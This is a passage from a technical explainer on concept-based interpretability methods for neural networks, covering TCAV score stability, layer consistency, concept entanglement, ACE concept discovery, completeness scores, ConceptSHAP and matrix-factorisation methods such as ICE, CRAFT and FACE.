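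Pattern CAVs take little compute because they need only averages. FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues show that the result is a positive multiple of a pattern CAV, so the two are identical once scaled to length 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV was, on average, about 46 times as fast as logistic regression.

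### How many random images are enough?

Even a method that is right on average gives a slightly different vector for each set of random images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) measures this variability by summing the variances of the vector's entries, and proves that for logistic regression, under mild conditions, the sum falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The reason is easiest to see for a pattern CAV. If the concept images are fixed, only the mean of the random images varies, and the mean of *N* independent draws has 1/*N* the variance of a single draw. Using ten times as many random images therefore cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

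Experiments tested the rule with 10 to 300 random examples, computing 50 CAVs at each size and repeating the whole procedure ten times. The rule held approximately for image, tabular, text, and image-text networks, and for each of the several methods used to compute the CAV. For a given amount of computing time, the difference of means gave the most stable vectors.

But the rule treats the concept images as fixed. When both sets are random samples, the covariance of a pattern CAV, as Schnoor and colleagues show, is

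Σ<sub>random</sub>/*n*<sub>random</sub> + Σ<sub>concept</sub>/*n*<sub>concept</sub>

where each Σ is the covariance of the activations within one set. Suppose an analyst has 30 striped pictures and 30 random ones, with the same spread. Increasing the random set to 3,000 would only about halve the variance, because the uncertainty from the 30 striped pictures would remain. After that, the analyst would need more pictures of stripes.

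### Why the score can stay unstable

The sensitivity for a single image is the gradient multiplied by the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*. Wenkmann and Garreau found, however, that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They warn that an analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and reach different conclusions about the same concept.

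The cause is the sign test. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity for one image as a normal variable centred on the true sensitivity μ, with variance σ²/*N*, where *N* now counts all the examples behind the CAV. The probability that the estimate is positive is then

Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If μ is a tenth of σ, 100 examples give the correct sign 84% of the time and 400 examples give it 98% of the time. If μ is zero, the estimate is positive half the time however many examples there are. It gets ever closer to zero, but the image still counts as either 0 or 1.

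Averaging over many zebra images does not make the TCAV score stable, because all of them share one CAV. A small error in that vector can change the sign of the directional derivative for many borderline images at once, so the errors do not cancel. The instability is worst for concepts with little influence on the class, which are often the ones an analyst is unsure about.

A better vector should make the score more stable when the sensitivities are small but not zero. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the usual variation to the classifier. They found that pattern CAVs gave steadier scores than the common support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, across four architectures and five datasets. However, Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as the number of random images grew, whether the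 vector came from the difference of means or from a trained classifier. These findings are compatible because a less noisy vector leaves fewer images on the borderline but can't give a stable sign to a sensitivity of zero.

### Several runs or one smooth score?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. In one experiment, they split 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs, and the variance of the average fell as the number of runs rose. With *s* independent runs, the variance should fall as 1/*s*.

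Splitting the examples across several runs leaves each run with fewer images, which makes its CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the example where μ is a tenth of σ, a single CAV from 400 examples gives a positive sign 98% of the time. If an analyst splits those examples into four runs of 100, the expected score for that image drops to 0.84. The average is steadier, but it understates how consistently the logit responds to the concept.

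Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting. Their α-TCAV computes one CAV from all the examples and scores each image by the smooth function Φ(α*S*), where *S* is its sensitivity. A small α pushes every result towards 0.5, while a very large α brings back the ordinary TCAV score. For a whole class, they first divide the sensitivity *S*<sub>i</sub> of each image by its standard error τ<sub>i</sub>, and then average over the *m* images:

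(1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Φ(κ*S*<sub>i</sub>/τ<sub>i</sub>)

The standard error is easy to compute for a pattern CAV. Taking the dot product of each example's activations with the gradient of image *i* gives one number per example. *S*<sub>i</sub> is the average of these numbers over the concept examples minus their average over the random examples, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary standard error of that difference.

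They recommend two values of κ, which controls how sharply the function rises. With κ = 1, each image contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of *s* separate runs, and its variance is no larger.

Suppose the standard error is 0.04. With κ = 1, an estimate of 0.02 contributes 0.69 and an estimate of −0.02 contributes 0.31, while a sign test would count them as 1 and 0. With κ = 1/2, which matches five runs, they contribute 0.60 and 0.40. An estimate of 0.2 contributes nearly 1 with either value of κ.

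For one image with a true sensitivity of zero, the normal model gives these variances:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Sign test with one CAV | 0.25 |
| Sign test averaged over five CAVs | 0.05 |
| Smooth function, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Smooth function, κ = 1/2 | 0.032 |

The smooth score reduces the instability but does not remove it. With κ = 1/2, its variance is about a third lower than that of the average of five runs. But none of these variances falls as the number of examples increases, because the estimate is divided by its standard error and both shrink at the same rate. With κ = 1, an image with no sensitivity is equally likely to contribute any value between 0 and 1.

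Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten species. For each setting, they drew 250 sets of 40, 160 or 400 examples. The score with κ = 1/2 varied least and closely followed the average of five runs, while ordinary TCAV varied most. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the sign-based scores did, so an analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts may not need the smooth scores.

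They also compared the scores with two reference vectors computed from many more images. For one, they compared all birds with an attribute to all birds without it, regardless of species. For the other, they compared birds within each species and weighted every species equally. The two vectors often gave different counts of images with positive sensitivity. A smooth score can account for uncertainty in a vector, but it can't correct a vector that represents something other than the intended concept.

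### One concept, several layers

An analyst must also choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs at two layers consistent if a step along the earlier one always has the same effect on the network as a step along the later one. If *f* maps the activations of the earlier layer to those of the later layer, this means

*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + *v*<sub>2</sub>

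for every image. A common operation between layers shows why this usually fails. Suppose *f* replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Raising an activation from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −2 to −1 has no effect. No single *v*<sub>2</sub> can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent vectors exist only if *f* is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along *v*<sub>1</sub>, which is unlikely in a trained network.

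They tested the consequences on ImageNet photographs and on Elements, a dataset of coloured and textured shapes they generated to control how each class depended on each concept. In one Elements network, the "cross" score for a single class was above neutral at one layer and below it at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

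To see how common this was, they computed a consistency score that is 1 if all layers agree on the sign of a concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers. If the results differ, the concept's influence depends on the layer, and analysts should not report only the layer that gave the expected answer.

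Aslam and colleagues propose E-TCAV, a method that needs less computation, for layers near the end of the network. When a layer is followed only by weighted sums, every image has the same sensitivity, and the dot product of the class's weights and the CAV gives the sign of that sensitivity. E-TCAV uses this result as an estimate for the few layers before it. The agreement between two layers, defined as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores, mostly stayed above 0.75 for up to four layers back.

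This saves a lot of computation, which matters if a developer wants to run the test repeatedly during training. But an agreement of 0.75 allows an average difference of 0.25. A layer that gave every concept a neutral 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5 with a layer that gave only 0s and 1s. E-TCAV therefore seems better suited to a quick search for strong effects than to a final result, and it doesn't justify skipping the earlier layers.

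### When the vector includes more than its label

A vector labelled "red" may also represent something else, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two vectors became slightly similar. When every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Colours that could not occur together had vectors with negative similarity, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

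This affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangle", in the version where triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high along with "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use colour. That is plausible, but high accuracy doesn't rule out a small positive effect of red on the logit. The score can't show whether red had such an effect, because it combines the sensitivity to red with the sensitivity to triangles.

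A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. The vector has separate entries for each position in the layer's grid. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the vector's entries back into the grid and compute the length of the part at each position. Plotting these lengths, which they call spatial norms, shows which positions affect the score.

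Because a CAV depends on where the concept appears in its examples, comparing CAVs from two sets of examples can reveal whether a network's response to a concept depends on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random ones.

### A plausible result from the wrong vectors

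Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Using 70 images per concept, they tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three features of the photographs that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. With random images as the negative examples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

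Nicolson and colleagues concluded from the cosine similarities between CAVs that the TCAV scores were uninterpretable, even though many scores agreed across layers and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. They suspect this happened because the opposing concepts shared their negative examples. The vectors may have represented little more than the presence of blood vessels. A relative CAV that contrasts regular with irregular vessels would be closer to what a doctor wants to know.

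The spatial norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top of the image, which suggested that the examples were unbalanced. Randomly flipping the examples improved the classifiers' accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers. However, "ruler" still had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, even though the classifiers were almost equally accurate at both.

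### Who chose the concept images?

The positive examples matter as much as the negative ones. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. The most direct way to find out whether this changes a TCAV result is to repeat the analysis with a second, independently collected set of concept images.

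Someone could also manipulate the concept images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that subtle changes to these images can make a relevant concept appear unimportant, or an irrelevant one appear important, without changing the network. The altered images often affected results at other layers and in other networks too. Because analysts reuse small sets of concept images, one altered set could distort many audits.

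Brown and Kvinge call for better security for the interpretation process as well as the model. An auditor should at least control the concept images and keep a record of them, particularly if the company under audit would otherwise supply them. Random noise in the concept images also changed the scores, so the same precautions help against accidental damage.

### Checks before trusting a score

A careful user could run the following checks, roughly in order of cost:

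1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out images, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If it is near 50%, stop. If it is high, use a pattern CAV for the sensitivity test.
2. Compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts, and plot its spatial norms. If an unexpected similarity or position appears, change the examples before looking at any TCAV scores, so that the scores don't influence the choice.
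3. Divide each image's sensitivity by its standard error and count how many results lie between −2 and 2. If most of them do, the score is mainly a count of uncertain signs, and a smooth score is a better summary.
4. Repeat the analysis at several layers before the final weighted sums, and report all the results.
5. Repeat it with new concept images from another source, and with different negative examples. If the answer changes, limit the conclusion to the images used, for example "stripes as they appear in these fabric photographs".

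## When is a set of concepts complete?

The checks above apply to a concept someone has already chosen, so they can't reveal that a classifier relies on something nobody thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) therefore automated the choice in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, finds candidate concepts in the images of a class and ranks them by TCAV score.

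### Discovering concepts with ACE

ACE explains one class at a time. For "police van", it starts with about 50 photographs of police vans and cuts each one into segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments tend to capture whole objects while small ones tend to capture parts and textures. It then stretches every segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer.

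Segments that look alike tend to have similar activations, so ACE groups segments by their activations. It uses k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its cluster. ACE then discards segments that are far from every centre. Each remaining cluster, such as one of tyres or police logos, is a candidate concept, and its segments serve as the concept images for TCAV.

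Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. People found the clusters easy to recognise: 30 participants asked to pick the odd one out of six images were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by people. Some rankings were surprising. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked for this class.

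They also tested whether the top concepts were enough for the network to recognise a class. When the network saw only the segments belonging to the five highest-ranked concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. When those segments were removed instead, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. These are strong results, but the test keeps or removes all the pixels in a segment, and a segment of a jersey may also show skin, lettering and a strip of the court, which the network can use too. The test therefore doesn't establish that "jersey" and four other concepts account for the prediction.

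The segments are another weak point. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) point out that ACE cuts up the images without using the network, so a segment may not match anything the network responds to. Stretching the segments also distorts their shapes and removes information about their size.

Yeh and colleagues objected that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most predictions unexplained. They proposed testing the whole set at once by discarding everything about each image except how well it matches each concept, then measuring how accurately the network can still classify the images.

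### Replacing activations with concept scores

In VGG-16's late layer, each of the 49 grid positions responds to one patch of the photograph, and neighbouring patches overlap. A list of 512 activations, one per channel, describes each patch.

Suppose we have *m* concepts, each represented by a vector of length 1 with 512 entries. Yeh and colleagues compute the concept scores of a patch in three steps:

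1. Scale the patch's activations to length 1 and take their dot product with each concept vector. A product near 1 means that the patch closely matches the concept.
2. Replace every product below a threshold β with zero. A low product shows only that the patch doesn't resemble the concept, so differences between low products carry no meaning.
3. Scale the resulting *m* numbers so that their squares add up to 1.

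If a patch's products with three concepts are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and β = 0.2, the second becomes zero. The resulting vector (0.3, 0, 0.4) has length 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives the scores (0.6, 0, 0.8). Joining the vectors for all 49 patches gives the photograph's concept scores. With ten concepts, 490 numbers replace the original 25,088.

The third step also discards information. A patch with the products 0.45, 0.1 and 0.6 matches the concepts better than the first patch but gets the same scores, because the scores show only the relative strength of the concepts in a patch. Yeh and colleagues included this step for numerical stability. A later book chapter, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), uses the plain dot products, without the threshold or the final scaling, so the same concepts could receive different completeness scores under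 the two definitions.

### The completeness score

If the concept scores retain everything in the activations that matters for the prediction, it should be possible to recover the prediction from them. But the rest of the network, *h*, takes 25,088 activations as its input, not 490 concept scores. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a function *g* that turns the concept scores back into a full list of activations, which then passes through *h* as usual:

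image → activations → concept scores → *g* → reconstructed activations → *h* → class

In their experiments, *g* is a small neural network with 500 hidden units. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this longer route with the accuracy of the original network:

η = (*A*<sub>concepts</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*A*<sub>model</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>)

*A*<sub>concepts</sub> is the accuracy with the best *g*, *A*<sub>model</sub> is the accuracy of the original network, and *A*<sub>chance</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing, all on images held back from training. Suppose a network with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate, and 70% accurate when it predicts from the concept scores. The completeness score is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Without subtracting chance accuracy, a useless set of concepts would score 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 in this example instead of 0.

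Training changes only *g*, not *h*. If *h* could change too, the procedure would amount to training a new classifier on the concept scores. That classifier might be accurate for reasons unrelated to the original network, and η would measure how well the concepts predict the labels, not how well they explain the network. Keeping *h* fixed means that the reconstructed activations have to work in the original network, and it also saves computation. But *g* is still trained, which is one reason a high η may not show that the network itself uses the concepts.

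The score depends on how many labels are correct, not on agreement with the network. Suppose the original network and the route through the concepts are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images. They disagree on 20% of the images, yet η = 1. Kůr and colleagues propose a measure that would detect this disagreement. It measures how closely the best possible function of the concepts can reproduce the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

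Yeh and colleagues advise in their 2022 chapter that analysts label more concepts when the score is low. If the score is high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may be relying on properties that are hard to put into words. The score also depends on the analyst's choices. One NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper lists the form of *g*, the number of concepts, the layer and the threshold β. A more flexible *g* may recover more from the same concepts, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

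### Two concepts that are useless apart

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a function called exclusive or, XOR for short. With two concepts, its output is 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, so that all four combinations are equally common:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
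| absent | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| present | present | 0 |

Someone who knows only whether concept 1 is present can predict the output with at most 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, because the output also depends on concept 2, which is as likely to be present as absent. Concept 1 alone therefore has a completeness score of 0, and so does concept 2. But someone who knows both can always predict the output, so the two concepts together score (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The example extends to any number of concepts. If the output is the XOR of ten concepts, any nine of them together score 0.

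Another NeurIPS reviewer called this example pathological, since a subset of the concepts usually carries some of the information. A majority vote among three independent concepts is closer to the usual case. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of the three are present, and each is present half the time. Knowing one concept lets us predict the output with 75% accuracy, so η = 0.5. Knowing all three gives η = 1.

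Two concepts also give only 0.5. They agree half the time, which settles the vote. Otherwise we have to guess, so the accuracy is again 75%. The second concept has added information, because we now know which predictions are certain, but accuracy doesn't measure that, and so neither does η. An analyst who adds concepts one at a time and stops when the score no longer rises could stop too early.

### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

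The completeness score describes a whole set. To divide it among the individual concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. They call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty set one at a time and recording how much η rises when each concept joins. A concept's share is its average contribution over all possible orders:

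*s*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] · [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of concepts that leaves out concept *i*, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. The factorial term is the fraction of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

In the XOR example, the two concepts can be added in either order. The first concept added leaves η at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each concept therefore contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its ConceptSHAP value is the average, 0.5.

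Shapley values are the only way to divide the score that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness score of the whole set.
- Symmetry: if two concepts always raise the score by the same amount, whichever set they join, they get equal shares.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we combine two completeness scores in a weighted sum, each concept's shares combine in the same way.

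Additivity lets Yeh and colleagues break the shares down by class. They compute a completeness score for each class from its images, using the same *g*, and divide that score among the concepts. A concept's overall share is the average of its class shares, weighted by the number of images in each class. The class shares show, for example, whether a concept matters mainly for rabbits or for many animals.

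The exact calculation is impractical with many concepts. A set of 53 concepts has about nine quadrillion subsets, each with its own completeness score. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate the shares with a regression method called KernelSHAP.

### Why TCAV can miss both concepts

TCAV uses gradients, so to apply it to the XOR example we need a logit that is also defined between 0 and 1. A simple choice is

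*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 2*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>

where each activation is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. This gives the correct output for all four combinations. The sensitivity to concept 1 is the gradient in its direction, which is 1 − 2*a*<sub>2</sub>. It equals 1 if concept 2 is absent and −1 if concept 2 is present.

The class with output 1 contains two equally common kinds of input, those with only concept 1 and those with only concept 2. The sensitivity to concept 1 is positive for the first kind and negative for the second, so its TCAV score is 0.5, the neutral value. Concept 2 also scores 0.5. The raw sensitivities to each concept average to zero. TCAV would therefore not show that either concept matters, even though the two together determine every output.

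Yeh and colleagues attribute this to a first-order assumption behind TCAV scores, that a concept pushes the output in one direction whatever else is in the image.

### Searching for a complete set

Since the completeness score measures how good a set of concepts is, an algorithm can also search for a set with a high score. Yeh and colleagues start with random concept vectors and adjust them together with *g* to maximise

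log *P*(correct label) + λ<sub>1</sub> · (closeness to nearest patches) − λ<sub>2</sub> · (similarity between concepts)

The first term, averaged over the training images, rewards recovering the right answer from the concept scores. It uses the logarithm of that answer's probability instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and can't be optimized with gradients.

The second term is meant to make the concepts recognisable. For each concept, the algorithm finds the *K* training patches that match it best and rewards a high average dot product between those patches and the concept vector. *K* is about half the number of images in an average class. Patches that lie close to the vector will probably look alike, so a person can name the concept by looking at them. The third term is the average dot product between different concept vectors. Subtracting it makes the algorithm less likely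 to find the same concept twice.

The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the balance between recognisable concepts and a complete set. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing large values that still give a high completeness score, usually above 0.95. They used 0.1 for the simpler networks and 10 for Inception V3.

Unlike ACE, this method looks for concepts in all classes at once, so several classes can share a concept. It also requires the correct labels, which methods that only cluster activations don't need.

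### Recovering known shapes

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images for which they knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. Some labels were simple, such as whether shape 3 was present, while others combined shapes, such as the XOR of shapes 2 and 3.

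Every method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning then looked at the ten patches nearest to each concept and chose the shape those patches shared. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. A separate alignment score, which needed no judges, measured how accurately the concept vectors could detect the five relevant shapes.

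| Method | Correct concepts out of 5 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| ACE with segments | 2.75 | not measured |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA and the other methods failed, some by finding the same shape twice, some by mixing two shapes in one concept, and some by finding shapes that had no effect on the labels.

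This is good evidence that training for completeness helps to find the concepts that matter, because irrelevant shapes were as common in the images as relevant ones, and clustering and PCA could not tell them apart. But the test was easier than analysing a real network. The team knew that there were five relevant concepts and asked for exactly five, whereas an analyst wouldn't know the number. Each concept was also a separate object, independent of the others, unlike stripes and horse-shaped bodies.

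### Grass, faces and 50 kinds of animal

The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception V3 network with 90% accuracy. The search returned 70 concepts, some of them nearly identical. Whenever two vectors had a dot product above 0.95, the team removed one, which left 53. Duplicates would have distorted the ConceptSHAP scores, because two copies of a concept would each receive only half its importance.

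Several classes shared concepts. One concept, whose nearest patches showed grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another, whose nearest patches showed an oval head with large black eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. We can tell from the grass concept's ConceptSHAP value that grass helps to recover the label, but not whether the network would still recognise a squirrel on a pavement.

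For each class, Yeh and colleagues showed galleries of example patches only for the most important concepts whose nearest patches were sufficiently similar to the concept vector. The galleries look convincing, but they don't show how much of the completeness score belongs to concepts that failed this similarity test and may be hard to name.

The method reached higher completeness scores than ACE, k-means and PCA on both the shapes and the animals, as expected, since it was the only one that trained for completeness. A version without the completeness term scored much lower, so the term accounted for most of the gain.

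### Four concepts in film reviews

The last experiment used a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Here, a "patch" was ten consecutive words. Four concepts were enough for a completeness score of 0.97. Since chance accuracy is 50%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 88.8%, from the concept scores alone.

To test whether the concepts affected the output, Yeh and colleagues collected the 500 phrases nearest to each concept, then added five of them, chosen at random, to the end of every test review. Before the change, the average output was 0.516, where higher values mean a more positive prediction.

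| Concept | Frequent words in its nearest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The researchers tested cause and effect by changing the input and measuring how the output changed. Adding phrases for the two negative concepts lowered the output, and adding phrases for the two positive concepts raised it. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a control with random words, in case any added text would disturb the network, and was satisfied by the team's reply. The results already provide a partial control, because all four changes added the same number of phrases but moved the output in different directions.

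The test is only partly causal because it changes more than the concept. If a phrase such as "awful in my opinion" is added, the network may respond to the word "awful" without using anything like concept 1. A cleaner test would change only how negative a review is. The team also only added phrases. If adding criticism lowers the output, that doesn't show that criticism explains the original prediction for a review that contained none. To test what explains the original predictions, the team would have had to remove or replace the relevant phrases in reviews that already contained them.

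The two measures also rank the negative concepts differently. Adding phrases from concept 1 had by far the larger effect, but concept 2 has the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may be better at detecting mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 would miss. This is possible because a concept can add to the accuracy without having a large effect on the average output. But the two ConceptSHAP values differ by only 0.026, and the values for all four concepts add up to 0.90, while the efficiency axiom requires 0.97. If estimation error caused this shortfall, it could also have reversed the order of the two concepts.

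### Matrix factorisation

Most later discovery methods go back to clustering's starting point, the activations, but allow a patch to contain several concepts. They put the activations of many patches into a matrix *A*, with one row per patch, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

*A* ≈ *UW*

The rows of *W* are concept directions, and each row of *U* gives how much of each concept one patch contains. K-means also fits this pattern, with each patch limited to one concept. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that ACE and its best-known successors all first find such directions and then score their importance. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods for finding directions differ only in the constraints they place on the matrices. Sparse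 autoencoders, which researchers use to find many directions in language models, belong to the same family.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which approximates the network's activations as the product of two matrices. All entries of both matrices must be zero or positive, so each patch is a sum of concepts, with none subtracted. Running the approximate activations through the rest of the network shows how well they preserve the prediction. In tests on two image datasets, PCA preserved the predictions best, non-negative factorisation was close behind, and clustering was worst. People found the non-negative concepts easier to interpret.

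*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorisation to image crops and repeats it at earlier layers to split a concept into more specific ones. It also replaces the TCAV score with a Sobol index, which measures how much the output varies when a concept's amount changes at random, including through its interactions with other concepts. This solves the problem with XOR. For an input that contains both concepts, each gets the maximum Sobol index of 1.

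Fel and colleagues also tested whether discovered concepts help people more than saliency maps do, a comparison missing from Kim and colleagues' study of saliency maps. Participants saw a network's predictions with explanations and then tried to predict its answers for new images. Each method's score was its users' accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. For a biased network that distinguished huskies from wolves, the concept-discovery methods CRAFT and ACE scored 1.53 and 1.15, and the best saliency method scored 1.34. For a network that distinguished two species of fox, however, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, so their users did worse than people without explanations.

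### When a close reconstruction changes the answer

ICE and CRAFT choose concepts to reproduce a network's activations, not its predictions. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstruction. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. A small error in the activations can change the prediction if it lies in a direction to which the logits are very sensitive.

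FACE adds to the factorisation a second term that penalises differences between the network's predictions before and after the reconstruction. With this term, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class in the same test. This is similar to Yeh and colleagues' objective, but the target is the network's own predictions instead of the correct labels. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people still find the resulting concepts easy to interpret.

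Kůr and colleagues prove that reconstruction does offer some protection:

error in the outputs ≤ *L* × error in the activations

Here *L* is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. A perfect reconstruction leaves the outputs unchanged. Otherwise, the guarantee is useful only if *L* is not too large, which is consistent with the failures Bhusal and colleagues found. In Kůr and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet-50, the actual errors were about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one step earlier.

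### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as "wheel", which can vary in several ways. MCD, by Vielhaben and colleagues, groups activations that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane, and treats each subspace as one concept. In their experiments, it needed fewer concepts than methods based on single directions to reach the same completeness.

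They define completeness differently, using the weights *w* that the final layer applies to the activations to compute a class's logit. They split *w* into a part that lies within the concept subspaces and a remainder *w*<sub>⊥</sub> at right angles to all of them:

η<sub>MCD</sub> = 1 − |*w*<sub>⊥</sub>|² / |*w*|²

Suppose a class has the weights (3, 4) for two activations, and the only concept covers the first activation. The remainder is (0, 4), so the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. This calculation requires no labels and no trained *g*, but it works only for layers followed only by weighted sums. It also does not account for how the activations vary. If the second activation had the same value for every image, it could not help distinguish images, but the MCD score would still be 0.36. Leaving out that activation would not lower Yeh and colleagues' score, since *g* could supply the constant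 value.

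## Does a high completeness score show that the model uses the concepts?

The trained map *g* in Yeh and colleagues' completeness score can fill in anything predictable from the concept scores, not only constant activations. A set of concepts can therefore get a high score even if the network uses none of them.

### What the map can fill in

In the toy network, the zebra logit is 3*a*<sub>1</sub>. If stripes (*a*<sub>2</sub>) appear on every horse-shaped body (*a*<sub>1</sub>) in the photographs and nowhere else, an analyst might propose stripes as the only concept. The map can then learn to output *a*<sub>1</sub> = 1 when it receives stripes and *a*<sub>1</sub> = 0 when it doesn't. The rest of the network, *h*, receives the correct value of *a*<sub>1</sub> and is right every time. The completeness score is 1, although *h* doesn't use *a*<sub>2</sub>.

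Keeping *h* fixed doesn't prevent this. *g* can do the classifying by predicting the class from the concept scores, then outputting a single fixed list of activations that *h* assigns to that class. Any concepts that predict the labels well can therefore score highly.

The score can exceed 1 because the formula compares the two routes' accuracies on the true labels, not whether the routes give the same answers. If a network with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate and the route through the concepts is 92% accurate, the score is (0.92 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.025. The concepts' higher accuracy doesn't help explain the network's mistakes.

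### Mixed concepts are just as complete

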